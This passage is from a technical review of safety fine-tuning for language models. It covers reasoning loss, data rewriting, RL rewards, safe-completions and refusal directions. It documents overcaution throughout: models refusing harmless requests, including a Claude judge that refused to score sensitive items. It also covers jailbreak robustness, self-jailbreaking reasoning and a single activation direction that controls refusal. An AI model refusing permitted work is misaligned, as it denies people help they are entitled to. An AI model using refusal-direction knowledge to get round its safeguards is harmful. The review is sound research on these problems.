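| SafeChain | 83.6 | 39.6 | 63.4 | 53.4 | 61.2 |
| **R1-8B** | 86.6 | 40.4 | 45.1 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 answers | 70.0 | 17.4 | 51.2 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| SafeChain | 83.2 | 40.5 | 54.9 | 62.3 | 62.8 |

Training on SafeChain left most reasoning scores nearly unchanged, but training on short GPT-3.5 answers to the same prompts cut LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. The form of the answers can therefore determine how much capability a model loses in safety training, even when more than half of the training data is harmless.

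The claim that SafeChain keeps reasoning intact needs two qualifications. First, the models gained little safety. After SafeChain training, R1-7B still gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the plain harmful requests in StrongREJECT and to about 40% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. Training that changes a model's refusals so little could also be expected to have little effect on its mathematical ability.

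R1-7B's apparent 24-point improvement on HumanEval is poor evidence that safety training helped. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect a fault in the test. The usual evaluation program starts each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script, which makes the model write code at once. A reasoning model then skips the thinking it relies on and scores too low, while a model that would have refused has to produce code and scores too high.

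The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huang and colleagues trained on 1,000 of SafeChain's plain harmful requests and left out its harmless half, the part that gives a model practice in answering normally. They also tested larger models that DeepSeek had not trained, and these lost the most capability. DeepSeek-32B, the model most like those Jiang and colleagues used, lost little capability and gained little safety, as theirs did.

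### Low-rank updates

Xue and Mirzasoleiman, the first to respond to the safety tax, kept the direct refusals but restricted the update. They trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. They used the same learning rate as Huang and colleagues but applied rank-1 LoRA to the MLP layers only, so each weight matrix they trained could change in only one direction. They tested accuracy on AIME, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP (another set of short programming tasks). Each model had eight attempts at each question, and they left out the sentence that forces a model to write code.

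The LoRA models became about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails and kept nearly all of their reasoning ability. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests, while the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse at coding and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on AIME. Full fine-tuning on the same data lowered accuracy much more. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully fine-tuned models would often refuse to write code, so part of their drop in accuracy came from needless refusals rather than lost skill.

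They then looked for the smallest update that still worked in the 14-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and close to the best on GPQA, and higher ranks brought no benefit. Within the MLP layers, changing one of the three matrices was enough. This was the "up-projection", which expands the internal state before the layer processes it. Changing either of the other two alone worked less well. Updating sixteen middle layers worked about as well as updating all 48 on AIME and GPQA, but updating sixteen early or late layers gave a worse trade-off.

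These results do not establish that LoRA makes every model safe without drawbacks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks because they considered other defences, such as input filters, necessary for them. A rank-1 update might be enough to recognize plainly worded harmful requests but too small to cover the many ways of disguising them. Both safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they do not measure how often the models refuse harmless ones.

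LoRA's advantage disappeared when they trained a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and tested it on three sets of short language-understanding questions. They attribute this to the type of skill tested, because in their theory a low-rank update does less damage to a complex ability such as reasoning. But the chat model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, so size could be the cause. Sun and colleagues' larger chat models also lost more than half of their instruction-following scores with LoRA, which favours the explanation based on skill type, although those runs used far more data and two rounds of training.

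### Rewriting the safety data

The second reply changed the data instead of the update. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, follow up the guess about DeepSeek-32B. One of them, Tiansheng Huang, also led the original safety tax study. Their method has the model that is about to be trained rewrite the safety data in its own words:

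1. Show the model the reasoning from an existing safety example and ask it to express the same reasoning in its own words. Do the same separately for the answer.
2. Throw out any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task of rewriting, and go back to the original text in those cases.
3. Train the model on the result with ordinary SFT.

Because the model only rephrases an existing refusal, the method is suitable even for a model that has largely stopped refusing.

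Xie and colleagues tested safety training on s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal and with two other sets of about 1,000 examples, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, in which the model reasons about safety before it answers. They used full fine-tuning for five epochs. The reasoning score is the average of GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The safety score is the average percentage of safe answers on JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. Before the safety stage, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety.

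| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the safety data recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning loss with DirectRefusal, more than half with R1-ACT and a fifth with STAR-1. Reasoning scores still fell by between 9 and 16 points. On s1.1-32B, with AIME in place of MMLU-Pro, the average score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 after training on the original DirectRefusal data and to 60.1 after training on the rewritten version.

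Some of the recovered reasoning came with weaker jailbreak resistance. On WildJailbreak, safe answers dropped from 98.8% with the original DirectRefusal data to 91.2% with the rewritten data in the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 91.6% to 82.0% in the larger one. Both differences are too large to be chance on 250 prompts. There was almost no difference on plain harmful requests, so a developer who tested only those would miss the drop.

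Two further experiments support the idea that unfamiliar text causes the damage. As the number of original DirectRefusal examples increased to 600, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its earlier answers, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When Xie and colleagues kept the number at 600 and rewrote a growing share of the examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. But rewriting also replaces a single stock thought with hundreds of different ones, and this greater variety could explain part of the improvement. The experiments do not separate the effect of variety from that of familiarity.

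Part of the tax in this experiment comes from answers that were unfinished or in the wrong form. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%. A model can only do that much worse than guessing if it often fails to give a usable answer. Even before this training, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7%, half the 57.4% of the chat model it was made from. Reasoning training is unlikely to have destroyed half of the model's knowledge. More probably, many answers hit the limit of 5,000 tokens or came in a form that the grader did not accept.

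### Reinforcement learning with graded rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the text is already in the model's style. *SAVeR²* builds a safety stage on this idea. It starts with a short warm-up that uses SFT on about 100 examples to teach the model to assess a request before answering it. It then scores the warmed-up model on a large pool of prompts and selects the prompts of moderate difficulty. When the researchers chose prompts at random instead, training did not stabilize.

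The main stage uses GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer to a harmful request earns four separate rewards:

- The reasoning explicitly considers whether the request is safe.
- Neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful material.
- The reasoning and the answer agree with each other.
- The answer is useful, for example because it offers a safe alternative.

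GPT-4o grades these points using guidelines that another model wrote for each prompt. The paper calls the rewards "verifiable", but the word better fits the other half of the training, which consists of mathematics and programming tasks. For those, a program can check the final answer or run the code.

The method also protects reasoning by correcting the safety gradient when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient:

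$$\tilde{g}_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - \frac{\min\big(0,\ \langle g_{\text{safe}},\, g_{\text{reason}} \rangle\big)}{\lVert g_{\text{reason}} \rVert^2}\; g_{\text{reason}}$$

When the gradients conflict, this formula makes the same correction as orthogonal gradient projection, Sun and colleagues' method for chat models. When they agree, this formula, which is one-sided, leaves the safety gradient unchanged, so safety training can also improve reasoning, while orthogonal projection still removes the component along the reasoning gradient. For example, if the reasoning gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the safety gradient is $(2, 4)$, their inner product is 4.4, and orthogonal projection would change the safety gradient to $(-0.64, 0.48)$.

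The table gives results for three DeepSeek reasoning models before and after the full procedure. The general average covers AIME, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU, and the safety columns give the percentage of safe answers.

| Size | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | General average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.9 → 99.4 | 56.0 → 98.0 | 45.9 → 47.4 | 41.4 → 40.0 |
| 7 billion | 52.1 → 99.0 | 53.2 → 98.4 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 48.6 → 50.4 |
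| 14 billion | 76.7 → 100.0 | 56.0 → 100.0 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 67.7 → 64.6 |

These combined results, which include jailbreak tests, are the best of any method in this group. The models also gave almost no unsafe answers when two automated attacks rewrote the StrongREJECT requests. The researchers then applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, using 15,000 prompts and 1,024 processors. The model's score rose from 38.0% to 73.0% on a test of whether the reasoning itself deals with the risk properly.

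The paper says that the method "effectively" eliminates the safety tax, but the MMLU scores do not fully support this. They fell in the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models and in DeepSeek-R1, where the score went from 86.6% to 85.3%. If the researchers used the whole test, all three drops are too large to be sampling error. The loss does not show in the general average because 30 AIME questions count as much as thousands of MMLU questions. One extra correct answer on AIME accounts for all of the rise in the 14-billion-parameter model's average.

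A second limit is that the training increased needless refusals. The safety scores for the 7-billion-parameter model match those of a version that refused 48% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, while the original model refused 5%. Adding harmless prompts to the training cut the refusal rate to 22% but lowered the safety scores by about 3 points.

Most of the protection against capability loss seems to come from reinforcement learning itself, and the gradient correction probably contributes less than the paper suggests. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on MATH-500 with the correction and 90.6% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Training without any mathematics or programming tasks also gave 90.6%, only about 2 points below the original model's score. Even plain GRPO with a single reward for safe answers lowered the general averages by just 1 to 4 points, whereas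 full fine-tuning on direct refusals had lowered s1.1-7B's MATH-500 score by 71 points.

Reinforcement learning does not always improve safety much. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO on 1,000 prompts. The share of unsafe responses fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%.

Their own method, ESPG, did better. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores the answers of each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. An extra term pulls the weights back towards their starting point:

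$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \hat{g}_t - \alpha\lambda\, (\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

Here $\hat{g}_t$ is the direction in which the scores improved, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards the original weights $\theta_0$. With just 30 training prompts, half of them harmless, ESPG reduced unsafe responses to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer mathematics problem out of 200. Without the pull, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8%, so staying close to the original weights did not hinder safety.

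The result comes from one training run of one model, and the same Claude model provided the training rewards and judged the final answers. The comparison with GRPO is uneven because the two methods used different prompts and amounts of training. The trained model also still responds unsafely a tenth of the time, and other methods show their largest losses at lower rates of unsafe responses.

### Whether the tax belongs to safety itself

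Models that became equally safe lost different amounts of reasoning ability, so learning to refuse harmful requests does not cause a fixed loss. Xie and colleagues' results for s1.1-7B allow the most direct comparison, because every row below uses the same harmful questions from DirectRefusal. QLoRA is a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights with less precision.

| Training | Reasoning average | Safe answers |
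|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, original text | 18.5 | 99.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, rewritten text | 48.7 | 96.3% |
| QLoRA, original text | 58.0 | 38.3% |
| QLoRA, rewritten text | 59.2 | 98.7% |

Three of these models are almost equally safe, yet their reasoning scores range from 18.5 to 59.2. Rewriting the text removed 30 points of the loss in reasoning, and the smaller update removed the rest. The data and the size of the update can therefore together account for the whole loss on these tests.

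The row for QLoRA with the original text is hard to believe, because the model's results on the three safety tests were identical to those of the untrained model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman made models safe with LoRA on the same dataset, although their learning rate was five times as high. Either the learning rate explains the difference or something went wrong in the run, so the row should not count as evidence that LoRA fails on unmodified refusals.

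Other results also suggest that a small change is enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. Training s1.1-7B on ten examples raised its average safety score from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Yong and Bach retrained the same model from the original chat model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss on GPQA or MATH-500. This shows that one model can both reason well and refuse harmful requests, although the safety training was not a separate final stage. About 37% of the responses that ended safely still contained arguments for answering, so the training made the model less likely to act on self-jailbreaking but did not remove it.

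The losses of 20 to 40 points are thus specific to full fine-tuning for several epochs on short refusals in an unfamiliar style. Safety training itself may cause a smaller loss. MMLU scores fell slightly in three of the four models trained with the most protective method, and training on rewritten data gave weaker resistance to jailbreaks than training on the original refusals. Recognizing a disguised request is harder than refusing a plain one, and it may require a larger change to the weights. The LoRA results don't show whether it does, because they cover only plain requests. A fair test would compare small and large updates at the same level of jailbreak resistance and the same rate of needless refusals, with several training runs for each.

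## Refusals of harmless requests

A safety stage can make a model less useful without changing its MMLU score, because the model may start refusing ordinary requests about medicine, crime or computer security. How often this happens depends heavily on the training data. Training on refusals alone can make a chat model refuse almost everything within a few hundred examples. Adding enough helpful answers to the data prevents most of the unnecessary refusals.

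### Why MMLU misses needless refusals

A model can refuse many harmless requests with little effect on its MMLU score. Few MMLU questions sound dangerous, and likelihood scoring gives the model no chance to refuse them. Even when the model has to write out its answers, if 2% of the questions sound dangerous and it refuses half of these, it loses at most one percentage point. The same model could refuse half the requests of a pharmacist who mostly asks about lethal doses.

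A model's general ability is also a poor predictor of how often it refuses harmless requests. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 harmless prompts written to look harmful. Llama-3.2-1B complied fully with 78% of them, while Llama-3.1-405B, which is about 400 times as large, complied fully with 56%. GPT-4.5 complied with fewer than half. These rates exaggerate the problem for ordinary users, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had refused.

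The same team trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples of careful answers to prompts of this kind. The two versions scored 68.5% and 68.6% on MMLU and were about equally safe when given harmful requests. But on the hard subset of OR-Bench, the share of useful answers was 53% without the extra examples and 77% with them.

### Manacá's three failed attempts with DPO

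Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, a small Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, is a good case study because Menezes and colleagues published their failures along with their final results. After general instruction tuning, the model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. The team had already tried DPO twice on its predecessor, and tried it again on this model.

The first attempt used preference pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset and did not make the model safer. The second used the predecessor's harmful answers as the rejected ones. A run of 24 steps had almost no effect. In a run of 153 steps, the training metrics became nearly perfect, with the refusal gaining probability relative to the harmful answer in almost every pair. Yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests, and its behaviour did not change even on requests from its training data.

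The published metrics help explain how this can happen. In the longer training run, the average reward for the refusals was 0.85, with $\beta = 0.1$. The reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the refusal's probability after training to its probability before, so the average log-ratio was 8.5. A typical refusal had therefore become about $e^{8.5} \approx 4{,}900$ times as likely. But if that gain were spread evenly over a refusal of 20 tokens, each token would become only $e^{8.5/20} \approx 1.5$ times as likely. A first token that had a 1% chance would then have a 1.5% chance, and the model would almost always begin with something else.

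The third attempt used about 28,400 pairs from other developers, and it failed too, so a small dataset cannot be the whole explanation.

### Three rounds of safety SFT

Supervised fine-tuning worked where DPO had failed. Menezes and colleagues followed a method from LLM-jp, a Japanese language-model project. The method trains the model directly on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general instruction data. They trained with LoRA for three epochs and adjusted the mixture over three rounds. The last two columns of the table show results on the small tests they used during this process.

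| Round | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| Second | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| Third (released) | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

In the first round, general data made up only about a tenth of the mixture, and the model refused half of the harmless requests. Raising that share to nearly half removed most of these refusals, but the model still refused some requests that were especially important to answer, such as how to help a friend in crisis. For the third round, the team added more examples of good answers to people in such situations. Menezes and colleagues warn that the released model may still refuse some of these requests.

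### How much general data to include

The three rounds changed more than one thing at a time, so the team ran a more controlled experiment. They kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers and trained six versions in which general data made up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the mixture.

With 10% general data, the model refused 11 of the 34 harmless requests. That number fell to 3 at 40% and 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful requests with up to 30% general data, and 14 or 15 of them with more. Menezes and colleagues describe 40% to 50% as the best range and recommend 40%.

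The samples are too small to locate an optimum. Needless refusals rise by two requests between 50% and 60%, and the safety results from 40% upwards differ by a single request. Each version also comes from only one training run. The drop from 11 needless refusals to 2 is large enough to be meaningful, so the scan supports including far more than 10% general data, but not any particular share between 40% and 60%.

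The scan also does not fully isolate the effect of the share of general data. The number of refusal examples stayed the same, so a higher share meant a larger dataset, with about 200 general examples at 10% and 2,700 at 60%. Because the number of epochs was fixed, the 60% version trained for more than twice as many steps as the 10% version. The benefit could come from the total amount of general training rather than its share.

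### Manacá before and after the safety stage

For the final evaluation, Menezes and colleagues used larger sets of 218 harmful and 184 harmless requests. The exams are ENEM, taken by Brazilian school-leavers; BLUEX, a set of university entrance questions; and OAB, the bar exam.

| Test | Before the safety stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | about 1–3% | 97.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | – | 9.2% |
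| Instruction following (IFEval in Portuguese) | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench in Portuguese, 1–10) | 2.54 | 2.67 |
| ENEM | 19.4% | 20.1% |
| BLUEX | 23.8% | 25.2% |
| OAB | 23.4% | 23.3% |
| Text classification (F1) | 45.0% | 45.1% |

The safety gain is clear. The 95% confidence interval for the final refusal rate runs from 94.1% to 98.7%, and the raw figure may slightly understate the model's safety. The team read the six answers that their automatic check had not counted as refusals and found that four were refusals in unexpected words. Only one gave real help with a harmful request.

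The 9.2% over-refusal rate is 17 of the 184 harmless requests. Menezes and colleagues give no rate for the model before the safety stage, so the increase is unknown. But the model refused almost no harmful requests before that stage, so it probably refused very few harmless ones, and the safety stage probably caused most of the 17 refusals. A competing Portuguese model, Tucano2-qwen, also refused 17 harmless requests, but none of the same ones, so two models with the same over-refusal rate can fail different users.

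The exam scores can't be used to tell whether the safety stage damaged the model's knowledge, because they were already close to what guessing would produce before that stage. A company could truthfully report "no loss on three national exams" without showing that the model had kept its knowledge.

The drop in instruction following is more informative, but it is also weak evidence. All the published scores on that measure correspond to whole numbers out of 36, which suggests that the test had 36 prompts and that the model followed two fewer of them after the safety stage. By itself, a drop that small could be chance, though it fits the larger IFEval losses that Sun and colleagues and Anthropic's automated researchers found in other chat models.

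The overall score for open-ended answers rose by only 0.13, and this small rise may hide a loss outside safety. The test has nine categories, including safety, where the score rose from at most 4.75 to 9.00. If the overall average includes safety, as it appears to, the other eight scores must have fallen slightly on average. The humanities score, for example, fell from 5.17 to 4.67.

### A judge that refused to judge

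Menezes and colleagues also found needless refusals in their own evaluation. They used Claude to score the open-ended answers, and it refused to score two of the six safety items for every model they tested, whatever the model had answered. Grading an answer is harmless, but the sensitive prompts in those items seem to have been enough to trigger a refusal.

The evaluation software dropped the two items and averaged the other four without warning. This can change a result considerably. A model that scored 10 on four items and 1 on the other two would have a true average of 7 but a reported average of 10. The team found the same omission in all eight of its previous reports that used this test.

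The team now publishes the number of scored items and the number of judge refusals beside each average. Mu switched to a judge without safety training. A developer who relies on a commercial model as a judge can't do that, so they have to count the missing scores.

### Refusal statements and explanations

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how many harmless requests a model refuses. A typical refusal combines a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", with an explanation of why the request is harmful. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on each part separately.

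The experiments used four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each trained with QLoRA on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. A larger language model rewrote the safety answers into the different forms, so every version of a model was trained on the same requests. The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered. The first two tests contain harmful requests, so a lower share is better. XSTest's harmless questions and OKTest, a similar set, contain requests that only look harmful, so a higher share is better.

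| Form of the training answers | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then explanation | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

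When Kim and Kim removed the stock refusal and kept only the explanation, the model answered far more harmless requests. For example, when a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the version trained with stock refusals declined on the grounds that the answer could cause harm, while the version trained only on explanations gave instructions. Explanations that named the requested action worked even better, perhaps because they taught the model which action was dangerous instead of which words were.

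Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation brought back most of the needless refusals, even though the phrase itself is not a refusal. This suggests that any fixed opening can cause needless refusals if it appears only in answers to harmful requests. Once a sensitive word makes the model produce that opening, the rest of the learned answer tends to follow.

Kim and Kim tested this idea by adding the stock refusal only to training examples that contained one word, such as "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", down from 88%. The drop was larger for "money", from 60% to 36%, but most of it also appeared when Kim and Kim tied the refusal to a different word. The rate also fell for the other three words, but only by 6 to 12 points, or three to six of the 50 test requests.

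Leaving out the stock refusal seems to reduce safety only slightly. Harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, however, the two forms differed by at most 3 points, and neither was consistently safer. On four sets of harder requests, including jailbreaks, the average rate of harmful answers was nearly identical. For Llama, it was 20% with explanations alone and 21% with the stock refusal as well.

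MMLU scores would have been a misleading guide to how useful these models were. Llama scored 52.3% when trained with both stock refusals and explanations, while the more useful version, trained with explanations alone, scored 46.5%. Mistral scored 46.6% with both and 50.9% with explanations alone. Kim and Kim call the capability differences negligible because the averages over six tests were close. The MMLU gaps are much too large to be sampling error, but they are in opposite directions for the two models, and differences between individual training runs could explain them.

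The experiment trained base models on a data mixture, rather than finished chat models in a final stage. A model that already learned a stock refusal in earlier training might not lose it so easily. Even so, removing the fixed opening from the safety data is an easy change for a developer to test.

### Five models in Arabic

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, started from finished chat models, which is closer to most developers' situation. They tested five Arabic-capable models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful human-written prompts. These large samples make the results much more precise than those of the Manacá scan.

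Training on refusals alone quickly made the models refuse most harmless prompts. After ten steps, or 320 examples, Llama-3-8B and the Arabic models ALLaM and Fanar refused at least 96% of them. Two Qwen models took longer but refused more than 80% after 30 steps.

Adding harmless examples prevented the collapse. The researchers tried several mixtures for each model and chose the one that produced the fewest needless refusals while still making the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts. Refusals made up only 5% of the chosen mixture for four models and 20% for Fanar. The researchers then tried DPO, with pairs that favoured refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones.

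| Model | Original: harmless / harmful refused | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 14.0% / 90.0% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

SFT made the two Arabic models safer and reduced their refusals of harmless prompts. The other three models also became safer but refused at least twice as many harmless prompts, even though 95% of their training examples were helpful answers. DPO then reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts in the Qwen models but increased both in Llama, even though Llama's preference pairs favored helpful answers over needless refusals.

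The best mixture in the Arabic study contained far fewer refusals than Manacá's, in which they made up about 44% of the examples. The difference may be due to how often the models refused to begin with. The Arabic study's models already refused 70% to 86% of harmful prompts and needed only a small increase, whereas Manacá almost never refused. Developers should therefore measure how often a model refuses before deciding how many refusals to add.

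DPO could also give inconsistent results. One Llama model trained with DPO refused 29.5% of harmless prompts, while another trained on the same examples in a different file order refused 74.8%. The training program reshuffled the examples, so file order may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that the next run will go as well as a successful one.

Automatic labels may understate over-refusal. On a balanced sample of answers, the judge model counted 16.7% of harmless prompts as refused, while human raters counted 23.3%. Answers that fail to refuse harmful prompts are not always dangerous. Of the 44 that raters did not consider effective refusals, 25 gave harmful help, and others were confused or only partly compliant. The study did not test general capability, so it cannot show whether the mixtures that limited over-refusal also preserved knowledge or reasoning.

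### Safe-completions

OpenAI instead changed what the training rewards. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that this can be fragile. When o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance, it answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

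Their alternative, called safe-completions, judges the answer instead. In the SFT step, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers safe alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

The scores in this example are invented. A user asks how car thieves work.

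| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions for stealing a car | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A one-line refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| An overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The overview gets the highest reward, so the model learns to say as much as it safely can. Safe advice and alternatives count towards helpfulness even when they do not fulfil the request. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The policy used to rule out almost any advice related to a crime, and now rules out answers that would make the crime meaningfully easier.

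### The matched experiment and the GPT-5 comparison

To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe-completions. Both had the same architecture, pretraining, general training and amount of safety training. A reasoning model then graded four answers from each version to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations.

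The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two versions were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, although the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with crime. Among safe answers, those from the safe-completion version were slightly more helpful on harmless and ambiguous requests and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4.

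Much of that last gain follows from the scale, which gives a plain refusal 1, general safety advice 2, and a useful safe alternative 3. A model that adds such an alternative to every refusal automatically gains one or two points. The smaller gain on harmless requests is better evidence about over-refusal.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts related to illegal behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. The share they rated as clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties.

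The differences between o3 and GPT-5 were larger than those in the matched experiment. GPT-5's reasoning version was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The matched experiment is better evidence, though, because o3 and GPT-5 also differ in their general training.

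Both versions in that experiment had the same amount of safety training, so the result shows that the choice of reward can make a model more helpful without a general loss of safety. The experiment measured helpfulness only on safety-related prompts, so the two rewards may still differ in their effects on mathematics, coding or MMLU.

### Whether later OpenAI models kept the method

OpenAI says that all the GPT-5 models used safe-completions, and it appears to have kept the approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section called "Safe Completions" and uses the rate of safe completions as its main safety measure. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgmental warnings. The measure's name does not establish that OpenAI still multiplies the same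 two scores in training.

OpenAI still trains some models to refuse more. Astra can refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests from users flagged as possibly high-risk. This spares other users some refusals of harmless requests, provided that the system flags the right people.

Safe-completions did not end over-refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares several model generations on requests about advanced biology. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. Higher is better in every column.

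| Model | Safe answers, severe-risk requests | Safe answers, dual-use requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests, about 30% instead of 15%. By GPT-5.6 Sol, needless refusals had nearly disappeared, after OpenAI added training examples near the line between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Sol's safety scores were slightly lower than GPT-5.5's, so part of the improvement may have come from Sol being more permissive in general. But compared with GPT-5.2, Sol refused far fewer harmless requests and was safer on severe-risk ones, while its safety score on dual-use requests was only one point lower.

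## Evidence from inside the model and from theory

A safety stage can add refusals without disturbing much else if refusing takes only a small change to the model and that change avoids the parts that other skills depend on. Studies of model internals support the first condition fairly well, at least for plainly worded requests. The evidence on the second is mixed and differs between models. Mathematical theories describe when a small change should spare older skills, but they assume a model much simpler than a real language model.

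### Refusal directions

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes an internal state for every token, a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched these states for a sign of refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the states for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

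$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer, for the few tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then kept the candidate that controlled refusals best and changed other behaviour least.

If a model's state had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 2), the refusal direction would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it to the state of a harmless request, say (1.2, 1.8), would give (3.2, 0.8), which is close to the harmful average. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction at a single layer, the chat models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, replying that yoga could be dangerous.

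One direction among thousands is therefore enough to trigger a refusal. This suggests that a safety stage has little to add, since fine-tuned models usually still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and only need to act on the distinction. It also suggests why models over-refuse so easily, since anything that pushes a harmless request along this direction can make the model decline it. But the experiment used finished chat models, so it shows how refusals work after training but not what the training changed.

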